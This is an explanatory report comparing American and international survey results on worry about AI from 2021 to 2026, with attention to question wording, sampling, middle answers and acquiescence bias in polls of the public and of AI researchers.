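# Worry about AI in 2025 compared with earlier years: what surveys of the public and of experts show

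## What counts as worry about AI, and who is asked?

Surveys of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) record how people feel about it, what they expect from it and what they want done about it. AI here means computer systems that perform tasks once thought to need a human mind, such as writing, recognising pictures or making decisions. Pollsters, universities and campaign groups all run these surveys. AI SHARE, a database from Purdue University, holds about 1,800 questions from 218 surveys dating from 2014 to 2023, and many more have appeared since the chatbot ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience at the end of 2022. Some surveys question the general public, and others question people who study or build AI. Whether any of these groups was more worried in 2025 than before depends first on what counts as worry.

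Psychologists and political scientists commonly divide an attitude into what a person thinks, feels and does. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) apply this division to AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warn that thoughts do not determine feelings and feelings do not translate directly into action. They found that the vast majority of the public opinion questions in AI SHARE ask about thoughts, but news reports tend to describe all the answers as "concern".

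### Five meanings of worry

In the best-known American survey question on AI, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes a person feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six rounds of this question, from November 2021 to June 2026. The answers show which feeling is stronger but not how strong either is, so a person who is very excited and very concerned gives the same answer as a person who feels a little of each. YouGov (2026) let respondents tick every word that fitted, from a list that included "cautious", "concerned", "skeptical" and "curious". Rethink Priorities, a think tank, does ask about strength, on a scale that runs from "Not at all" through "Only a little bit"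 and "A fair amount" to higher levels.

Questions about net harm ask people to weigh AI's effects rather than report their emotions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, offers three answers: more harm than good, equal amounts of both, and more good than harm. Quinnipiac University (2026) offers only the first and last, and asks about the respondent's own day-to-day life, whereas Gallup asks about society. Respondents who see a rough balance can say so in Gallup's survey, but in Quinnipiac's they must choose harm or good, or decline to answer.

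Many surveys list dangers and ask people how serious each one is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked about dangers including job losses, impersonation, inaccurate information and biased decisions, and counted anyone who answered "extremely" or "very" concerned as highly concerned. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave AI researchers eleven scenarios, from fake videos to the engineering of viruses, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that a high rating could mean that a researcher thinks the scenario would be disastrous, that it is likely, or both.

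The same survey also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which writers on the subject call existential risk. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. One version asked about the risk in general, one about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and one about the next hundred years only. Everyone also answered a broader question, for which they had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers to that question depend on this assumption, which they may not share.

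Some social scientists distrust such numbers altogether. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the format treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing a danger. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and its surveys, replies in the project's *FAQ* that policy already rests on guesses about the future, mostly unstated ones, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for reliable forecasts. The two positions are closer than they sound. A researcher's probability estimate is useful for a study of worry because it is good evidence of what that researcher takes seriously, though it is much weaker evidence of what will happen.

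Finally, surveys cover what people want done about AI. Pew asks whether respondents worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and how much priority society should give to research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked American adults in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) how society should govern the development of advanced AI. Support for rules is a poor measure of fear, though. People can favour restaurant inspections without being afraid to eat out, and someone who fears an AI catastrophe may still oppose a pause because they think a rival country would ignore it.

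One person's answers to the five kinds of question can differ widely. Consider an invented respondent, Ruth, who keeps the accounts of a small clinic. A chatbot saves her an hour a day, so she tells Pew that she is more excited than concerned about AI. When Gallup asks her to weigh the harm against the good, she says equal amounts. When a pollster reads her a list of dangers, she says she is extremely concerned about impersonation, because last spring a caller with a copy of her son's voice asked her for money. She puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand, and she thinks the government will do too little to regulate the technology. These answers are consistent, but Ruth would count as unworried on the concern-excitement question and as one of the most worried people in the country on impersonation.

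Suppose that a year later the clinic cuts her hours and gives part of her work to the chatbot. She may now be more concerned than excited, even though her estimate of the chance of extinction hasn't changed. A pollster would find that worry has grown by repeating the question about feelings, but not by repeating the one about probability. Researchers can check which answers go together by asking the same people several of these questions. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about worry, net harm, extinction, a pause in research and regulation in a single questionnaire.

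### The people who answer

"The public" usually means the adults of one country, and the surveys with the longest records cover the United States. British data come mainly from the Office for National Statistics. O'Donovan and colleagues reused its 2023 questions to compare researchers with the British public.

These surveys count as an AI researcher anyone the survey team found through published AI research, whether that person works in a university or a company. The teams search different sources. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading venues. It used two conferences in 2022 and six conferences and journals in 2023, when it contacted about 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), started from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside publication. They collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories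 and e-mailed 99,516 of their authors, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of those who answered, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations.

Pew's "AI experts" are a still broader group. Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024, kept those living in the United States, and asked each to confirm that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so a lawyer who speaks on AI regulation can count as an expert for Pew but would never appear in the AI Impacts sample. Because nobody knows the true make-up of the expert population, Pew did not weight the answers and says they represent only the experts who responded.

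Company staff are the hardest group to reach, since AI companies do not give pollsters lists of their employees. Those who publish appear in the researcher surveys, and Pew separates experts at private companies from those at universities on some questions. But the private companies in Pew's category may not build advanced AI, and the UCL team combined industry with the public sector in describing its sample. Engineers, managers and sales staff who never publish or speak at conferences are missing from all of these surveys.

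Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in past forecasting tournaments, where organisers score each prediction once the outcome is known. Most have no special knowledge of AI. AI researchers have that knowledge but generally no special skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about their own respondents. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, along with specialists in AI and in other catastrophic risks, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues describe that panel in their paper.

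### How surveys find people and put questions

A tracker is a question that pollsters repeat in the same words over several years. Only trackers can show directly whether worry has risen, and there are few of them. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States, only a handful of repeated questions inside larger surveys. Pew changed the wording of its question after 2021, when it had referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, so the strict series begins in December 2022. Gallup has asked its question about harm and good every year since 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The UCL and Future of Life Institute surveys were one-off, so they cannot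 show change over time.

Chance alone moves the figures a little from one round to the next. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for its 2026 sample of 3,488, so a two-point shift between two samples of that size may reflect only who was selected.

That margin has a clear meaning because Pew uses a probability sample. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. Gallup recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers. An opt-in sample, such as YouGov's, consists of people who volunteered for a survey panel. The pollster then weights the answers. For example, if people over 65 make up a tenth of the sample but a fifth of the population, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects for imbalances the pollster can measure, such as those in age, sex or education,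 but it corrects less well for traits the formula leaves out. In surveys about AI, comfort with technology is a likely source of bias, since people who enjoy filling in online questionnaires may also be more at ease with technology than other people.

The main weakness of the surveys of researchers is their low response rate, the share of people invited who complete the survey. AI Impacts reports 15 per cent for 2023. It paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong fears about AI would have no special reason to join. The UCL team offered no payment and reports a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that figure corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3 per cent of those invited (5,318 people) finished it, and the analysis used answers from 4.3 per cent (4,260 people).

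The UCL survey asked researchers both closed and open questions about their worries. They ticked possible harms on a list, and they answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 open replies by hand into 51 categories. The two formats would give different results even if the same person answered both, because a list can prompt people to tick dangers they seldom think about, while asking for one thing leaves out every worry except the largest.

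### When people answered

A survey's field date is when people answered it. The table lists it beside the publication date, which can be years later. In another survey series, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned a national panel about AI twice in 2026.

| Survey | Group | Sample size | Field date | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, concern-excitement question | US adults | 5,023 | 9–15 June 2025 | September 2025 |
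| Pew Research Center, same question | US adults | 3,488 | 22–28 June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center, public half of paired survey | US adults | 5,410 | 12–18 August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Pew Research Center, expert half of paired survey | "AI experts" in the US | 1,013 | 14 August–31 October 2024 | April 2025 |
| Gallup with Bentley University | US adults | 3,270 | 4–11 May 2026 | July 2026 |
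| Rethink Priorities, second wave of its Pulse survey | US adults | about 5,600 | February–April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults | 2,000 | 29 September–5 October 2025 | October 2025 |
| YouGov | US adult citizens | 1,099 | 31 March–2 April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second wave | US adults | 1,320 | 16 June–19 July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | AI researchers | 738 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | October 2025 (journal) |
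| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI researchers | 2,778 | 5–24 October 2023 | October 2025 (journal) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | 4,260 | 20 June–22 July 2024 | March 2025 (report), March 2026 (paper) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | AI researchers | 1,580 | 2024 | undated web page |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | 88 | 2022 | 2023 |

The gap between when people answer and when the results are published is mostly weeks or months for surveys of the public, but for surveys of experts it is long enough to mislead. Pew's comparison of experts and the public came out in April 2025, but both groups had answered in 2024, before that year's American elections, so their views on whether government would regulate AI properly concern a different political situation. The paper by Grace and colleagues has a journal date of October 2025 but reports answers from 2022 and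 2023, and the 2022 group answered before ChatGPT existed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round, from 2024. None of the researchers, experts or superforecasters in the table answered in 2025.

The UCL survey is the easiest to misdate, because its 4,260 respondents answered in the summer of 2024 but the results were published in both 2025 and 2026. They first appeared in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices* (2025), then in March 2026 in a paper by O'Donovan and colleagues. Both publications report the same answers, so comparing them can't show a trend. Within weeks of the first publication, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the answers predated reasoning models, the AI systems that work through a problem in steps before they reply.

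## Was the public more worried in 2025 than in earlier years?

Surveys of the American public have no such gap, because pollsters asked thousands of people about AI during 2025 and published many of the results within months. Americans were much more worried in 2025 than in 2021 and 2022. Compared with 2024, the trackers from Pew, Gallup and Rethink Priorities show little or no change, although YouGov recorded growing pessimism in the first half of 2025. Comparisons with 2023 conflict, as Rethink Priorities found more worry in 2025, Gallup found less, and Pew found about the same. Several of the figures then rose in 2026.

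### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports results from all six rounds of the concern-excitement question. The table gives the percentage of US adults who chose each answer.

| Year of answers | More concerned | More excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
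| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

The title of Pew's chart is accurate for the period as a whole, but nearly all the growth in concern came between the December 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share of people who felt more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, while the share who felt both equally fell by 10 and the share who felt more excited fell by 5. These totals don't show how individuals' views changed. Some people may have gone from excitement to mixed feelings while others went from mixed feelings to concern.

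The change of wording after 2021 does not explain the jump. In December 2022, Pew got 38 per cent with the new wording, almost the same as the 37 per cent it got with the old wording. The rise came in the next round, less than eight months later, with no change in the question.

Since 2023 the share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. The dip to 50 per cent in June 2025 and the return to 52 per cent in June 2026 are small enough to be chance. Pew's series therefore gives no good evidence that concern fell in 2025 or rose in 2026.

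Comparisons that skip the years in between can hide when concern rose. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported the June 2025 figure as "up from 37% in 2021". That is correct, but a reader who sees only those two numbers could easily conclude that concern rose in 2025. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, similarly compares 2021, when concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, with 2026, when they did so by more than five to one. The ratio had already passed five to one in 2023.

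Other answers to Pew did change between 2024 and 2025. The share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, but concern did not rise with it after 2023. Kennedy and colleagues also found that 61 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Most of that increase matches a fall in the share who were unsure, from 26 to 21 per cent. Wanting more control is not the same as worry, but it is one sign of growing unease in 2025 that the concern-excitement question did not pick up.

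Worry can be high even when it isn't rising. In June 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high, while only 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. Even so, 73 per cent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

### A fall and a recovery in Gallup's figures

The Bentley-Gallup survey of 2023 was the first to ask whether AI does more harm than good, and 40 per cent of the 5,458 adults surveyed from 8 to 15 May said that it does. The share was 31 per cent a year later, according to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, based on 5,835 adults surveyed from 29 April to 6 May 2024. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports the same share among 3,007 adults surveyed from 5 to 12 May 2025. In May 2026 it was 39 per cent.

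The whole fall therefore took place between 2023 and 2024, with no change in 2025. Gallup's report on the 2025 round describes Americans as "increasingly neutral", but it compares 2025 with 2023, and most of that shift had happened by 2024. The share who saw equal amounts of harm and good was 50 per cent in 2023, 56 per cent in 2024 and 57 per cent in 2025.

The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is too large to put down to chance. If opinion had stayed the same, two simple random samples of the sizes Gallup used in those years would differ by more than about 2.4 points only one time in twenty. Weighting widens that margin somewhat, but not to eight points. Gallup also runs the survey in the same few weeks of spring each year, so the season can't account for the difference. But the rise only returned worry to its level in 2023, when the series began.

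Trust in business follows a similar path, though it has not fallen all the way back to its 2023 level. In 2023, 21 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The share rose to about 23 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025, then slipped to 27 per cent in 2026. This is the clearest case of a measure that improved in 2025, even though Americans that spring judged the balance of harm and good exactly as they had a year earlier.

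Gallup also asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks worse than people, as well as people or better. The share of Americans who said "worse" was lower in 2026, by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Americans' opinion of AI's abilities had therefore improved slightly, although their opinion of its effects had returned to its initial level.

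### More worry than in 2023, according to Rethink Priorities

Pulse, a repeated survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, asks how much people worry about the impact AI might have on their lives and on society. Its first wave ran from July to September 2024 and its second from February to April 2025. The think tank's earlier figures come from two other surveys it ran in April and June 2023.

Most Americans in the second wave were not very worried. Nineteen per cent answered "Not at all", 37 per cent "Only a little bit" and 29 per cent "A fair amount", which leaves about 15 per cent for the stronger answers. The results had changed little since the summer of 2024, when 41 per cent answered "Only a little bit" and 27 per cent "A fair amount".

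To compare whole sets of answers, the think tank uses a measure called the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a person drawn at random from the 2025 survey reported more worry than a person drawn at random from a 2023 survey, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that the two years do not differ, and a value of 1 would mean that everyone in 2025 was more worried than anyone in 2023. In an invented example with 100 pairs, the person from 2025 is more worried in 44, the person from 2023 is more worried in 26, and 30 are ties. The ties add 15 to the 44, which gives 59 out of 100, or 0.59.

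Rethink Priorities found that value when it compared early 2025 with April 2023. Against June 2023, the value was 0.57. It calls these increases modest but reliable, which seems fair, since a random person from 2025 was only slightly more likely than not to be more worried than a random person from 2023. The comparison with the summer of 2024 gave only 0.51, with an uncertainty range of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.50 means no change.

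The result shows that answers as a whole shifted towards worry after the spring of 2023 and that most of the shift was over by the summer of 2024. It doesn't show how many individuals became more worried, because the measure compares random pairs of people rather than the same person in both years. It therefore doesn't support Rethink Priorities' interpretation that 57 to 59 per cent of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023.

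About half of the respondents in the same survey also rated their agreement with several statements about AI, including one that it poses significant danger. Agreement hardly differed between the 2024 and 2025 waves. The think tank suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but it wanted another wave before concluding this. It also thought a major event involving AI could push worry up again.

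Rethink Priorities and Gallup both found little change between 2024 and early 2025, but their results differ for the year before, when worry rose in one series and belief in net harm fell in the other. The difference in their questions could explain this, since a person can worry more about AI and still come to see more good in it.

### Did worry begin to rise during 2025?

Gallup's 2025 round ended on 12 May and Pew's on 15 June, so neither covers the second half of the year. YouGov, which asked its question more often, found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March 2025, 41 per cent in April and 47 per cent in June. That rise of 13 points in six months is almost as large as the one Pew found between 2022 and 2023.

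Fear of extinction also rose, but later and by less than pessimism about society. In March 2025, 37 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. YouGov described this as little changed from December, although pessimism about society had its first increase over the same period. By June the share was 43 per cent, with 16 per cent "very concerned" and 27 per cent "somewhat concerned".

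These figures are the best evidence that worry grew within 2025, but they need some caution. YouGov uses an opt-in sample, and Pew's survey in the same month as YouGov's June round found no increase in concern over the previous year. Gallup's May survey also found no change in how people weighed AI's harm against its good. Pew and Gallup both use probability samples and leave much longer gaps between rounds. People's expectations for society may have worsened in the spring of 2025 before their feelings about daily life did, but a change in who took part in YouGov's polls could also have contributed to the rise.

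YouGov's later figures do not show whether opinion changed after June 2025, because the answer options were different. In March 2026, 47 per cent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, YouGov (2026) found in a poll with *The Economist*. The June 2025 figure was also 47 per cent, but the 2026 poll offered choices running from "entirely" positive to "entirely" negative, with a middle option for equal effects that 27 per cent chose.

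In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to bring more harm than good to their own daily lives, while 38 per cent expected more good. In March 2026, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Pessimists gained eleven points while optimists lost only four, so many people who were undecided in 2025 may have since decided that AI would do more harm.

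Gallup's May 2025 poll showed no increase, but Quinnipiac had recorded a large one by March 2026. If both polls measured the same change in opinion, most of it happened in the ten months between them. Part of that period was in 2025, so worry may well have been higher in December 2025 than in January. None of the yearly probability trackers has an autumn 2025 round that would show this, so conclusions about 2025 based on them apply only to the spring and early summer.

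The table puts the main series from 2023 onwards side by side. All figures are percentages of US adults.

| Tracker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52 | 51 | 50 (June) | 52 (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40 (May) | 31 (April–May) | 31 (May) | 39 (May) |
| Rethink Priorities: worry "A fair amount" | – | 27 (July–September) | 29 (February–April) | – |
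| YouGov: effects on society will be negative | – | 34 (December) | 40 (March), 41 (April), 47 (June) | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in own life | – | – | 44 (April) | 55 (March), 53 (September) |

### Worry about jobs

Expectations of job losses from AI also did not rise until the 2026 surveys. In both 2023 and 2024, 75 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. The share was 73 per cent in 2025, which Gallup treated as stable, and 79 per cent in 2026. Unlike answers about whether AI does more harm than good, this figure had not fallen much before it rose, so the 2026 result is the highest of the four years. Quinnipiac recorded a steeper rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026.

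Between March and June 2025, YouGov's respondents became more pessimistic about AI's effects on society, but the share who believed that AI would cut the number of jobs in their own industry fell. This pessimism was therefore not simply a growing fear of losing one's own job. A nurse, for example, may think that AI will put many office workers out of a job but see little danger to nursing.

YouGov has asked working adults twice a year since January 2021 how worried they are that their job could be automated within their lifetime. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) counts this tracker among the few sources that allow comparisons over several years, along with another YouGov series on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. In February and March 2026, 41 per cent of employed Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they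 were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. That share is high, but there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with.

### The mood in late 2026

Roser compared five recent surveys, all with probability samples, and in every one more Americans gave a negative answer about AI than a positive one. In the latest, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October 2026, 17 per cent considered AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2 per cent an "extremely good" one.

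Another of the five comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran its first round of 2026 from 17 February to 20 March. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 42 per cent of 1,330 adult citizens expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, 17 per cent expected a positive effect, and about a third expected good and bad effects in equal measure. More people chose "very negative" (22 per cent) than "very positive" (7 per cent).

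Quinnipiac's figures suggest that the rise in pessimism slowed or stopped during 2026. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed from March. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 30-point gap between that figure and YouGov's 43 per cent from June 2025 does not measure a rise in concern, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and a person can easily be concerned about a possible threat without taking the end of humanity very seriously.

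Many Americans also think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a research partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation NORC. From 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly, 25 per cent that the pace was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow. In February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63 per cent said the pace was too fast, 19 per cent about right and 2 per cent too slow. Pew's respondents could also say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, so the similarity between 63 and 64 per cent is weaker evidence of a stable opinion than it looks. YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in a poll from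 9 to 11 May.

Pew surveyed the public again from 12 to 18 October 2026, with a sample of 5,273 adults. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people were worried about AI moving too fast. The shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schooling over the next twenty years also rose sharply. Four months earlier, Pew's concern-excitement question had given almost the same result as in 2023, even though opinions on particular effects of AI were changing. That question can miss growing worry, because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 can't use it to report that they have become more worried.

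More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. In September, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

### How other countries compare

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all the countries.

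The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor. Its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35 per cent of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative and 10 per cent called it positive, while a majority thought it mixed. Americans were the most likely of any nationality to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also among the more nervous and less excited countries. Yet American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally, so the split between fears for the country and fears for oneself appears here too. Forty-nine per cent of American workers said that AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62 per cent across the 32 countries.

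A newer survey by Gallup and Microsoft asked about emotions in 37 countries, and its organisers plan to extend it to 140. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because elsewhere people tended to feel better about AI where more of them used it. The label may be premature, since Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, had not yet seen results from Germany or France. He also warned that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry it into their answers about AI, and that the data can't separate that stress from worry about AI.

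All three surveys show where worry is high, but not whether it has grown. Ipsos repeats its survey every year and found English-speaking countries among the more nervous in both 2025 and 2026. This suggests that the ranking of countries is stable, but worry could have risen or fallen everywhere without changing that ranking.

Britain has its own repeated surveys, from the government, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but the wider research on British opinion does not show a simple trend. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed studies from Britain and the United States and found mixed evidence on whether people view AI more positively or negatively, and on how their views are changing. They concluded that the public in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, and they caution against applying their findings to other parts of the world. The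 claim that worry jumped in 2023, held steady into the middle of 2025 and rose again in 2026 is therefore a claim about Americans, and even for them it combines several trackers whose trends differ.

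## How far do the results depend on how the question is asked?

In February 2026, 31 per cent of Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next twenty years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Four weeks later, 55 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Both pollsters used random samples, and opinion is very unlikely to have moved 24 points in a month, so most of the gap comes from the questions. The table compares these two results with four others from the first half of 2026, all from probability samples. The figures are percentages, and a dash means respondents had no such option or the pollster gave no figure.

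| Question | Field date (2026) | Negative | In between | Positive | Not sure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: AI's impact on you personally | February | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Pew Research Center: AI's impact on society | February | 40 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the United States | February–March | 42 | about 33 | 17 | – |
| Quinnipiac University: harm or good in your daily life | March | 55 | – | 34 | 11 |
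| Gallup: harm or good to society | May | 39 | 52 | 9 | – |
| Pew Research Center: concerned or excited | June | 52 | 37 | 9 | – |

### The middle answer

Roser points out that when a pollster offers a middle answer, many people take it and few choose the positive one. The figures from Gallup and Quinnipiac give a rough idea of what these people say when there is no middle answer. In Gallup's survey, 39 per cent chose harm, 9 per cent good and 52 per cent equal amounts of both. If the same people had answered Quinnipiac's question and produced Quinnipiac's results, harm would have gained 16 points and good 25, and the other 11 per cent would have had no opinion, which suggests that people in the middle lean towards good. The calculation is crude, because Quinnipiac asks about the respondent's own life and Gallup about society. Still, it helps to explain why pessimists outnumber optimists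 by more than four to one in Gallup's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

A news report that leaves out the middle group can mislead as much as a question that does. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, in which 43 per cent of adults thought the risks and benefits of AI were equal, 28 per cent saw more risks and 14 per cent saw more benefits. Someone who reads only the last two figures will learn that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but will miss the largest group.

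The number of steps on the answer scale may matter too. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 41 per cent of Americans expected more harm than good from AI, 46 per cent expected equal amounts and only 9 per cent expected more good. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that in Rethink Priorities' poll that April, 31 per cent expected more harm, 19 per cent equal amounts and 48 per cent more good.

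Elsey and Moss could not identify the cause, but they mention that their scale had more steps and that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". With more steps, people with a slight leaning could express it instead of choosing "equal". That would explain the smaller middle group, but not why fewer people expected harm. Monmouth's description may bring hostile machines to mind, but it is probably not the main reason, because Gallup's results from May 2023 were close to Monmouth's. The online sample that Rethink Priorities used may also have been friendlier to technology than the population.

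### "Not sure"

Pew offers "not sure" on many of its AI questions because some people have given the subject little thought. In August 2024, 43 per cent of Americans expected AI to harm them, 24 per cent expected it to benefit them and 33 per cent were not sure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, compared the unsure group to undecided voters. If a pollster left that group out, the share expecting harm would rise from 43 to 64 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

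Pew's concern-excitement question has no option for people without an opinion, and only about 1 per cent of respondents leave it blank. Some of the 37 per cent who chose "equally concerned and excited" in June 2026 may therefore have had no real opinion.

### Two trends from the same respondents

The choice of question can also affect whether worry seems to have grown. In August 2024 and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked each sample two questions. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely moved, from 51 to 52 per cent, but the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Since the same people answered both questions and the weighting was the same, the difference must come from the questions.

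### Statements that invite agreement

Some surveys read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that less educated and less informed respondents are especially likely to agree with whatever they hear, a tendency called acquiescence bias. It recommends asking respondents to choose between two opposing statements instead.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023, that used agree-disagree statements. In it, 48 per cent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57 per cent agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". These shares add up to 105 per cent, so some respondents probably agreed with both statements, even though a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity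 should doubt that humanity can control it.

A few people in opt-in samples agree with nearly everything, often because they want the reward for finishing and don't read the questions. Mercer (2026) analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 people from November 2024 in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. Seven per cent answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences, and 10 per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In an earlier Pew study, only 1 to 2 per cent of respondents in probability panels said "yes" that often.

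Suppose 40 per cent of sincere respondents agree that AI is likely to cause extinction, and 7 per cent of the sample are bogus respondents who agree with everything. The poll would then report 44 per cent agreement. This four-point error is large enough to look like a trend if the share of bogus respondents changes between rounds.

Pollsters can remove many of the people who habitually answer "yes". In Mercer's test, screening with questions that no one, or almost no one, could truthfully answer "yes" to cut their share of the sample from 7 to 1 per cent. Ordinary attention checks are less reliable, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* concludes that they do not fully solve the problem.

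### Worry for oneself and for society

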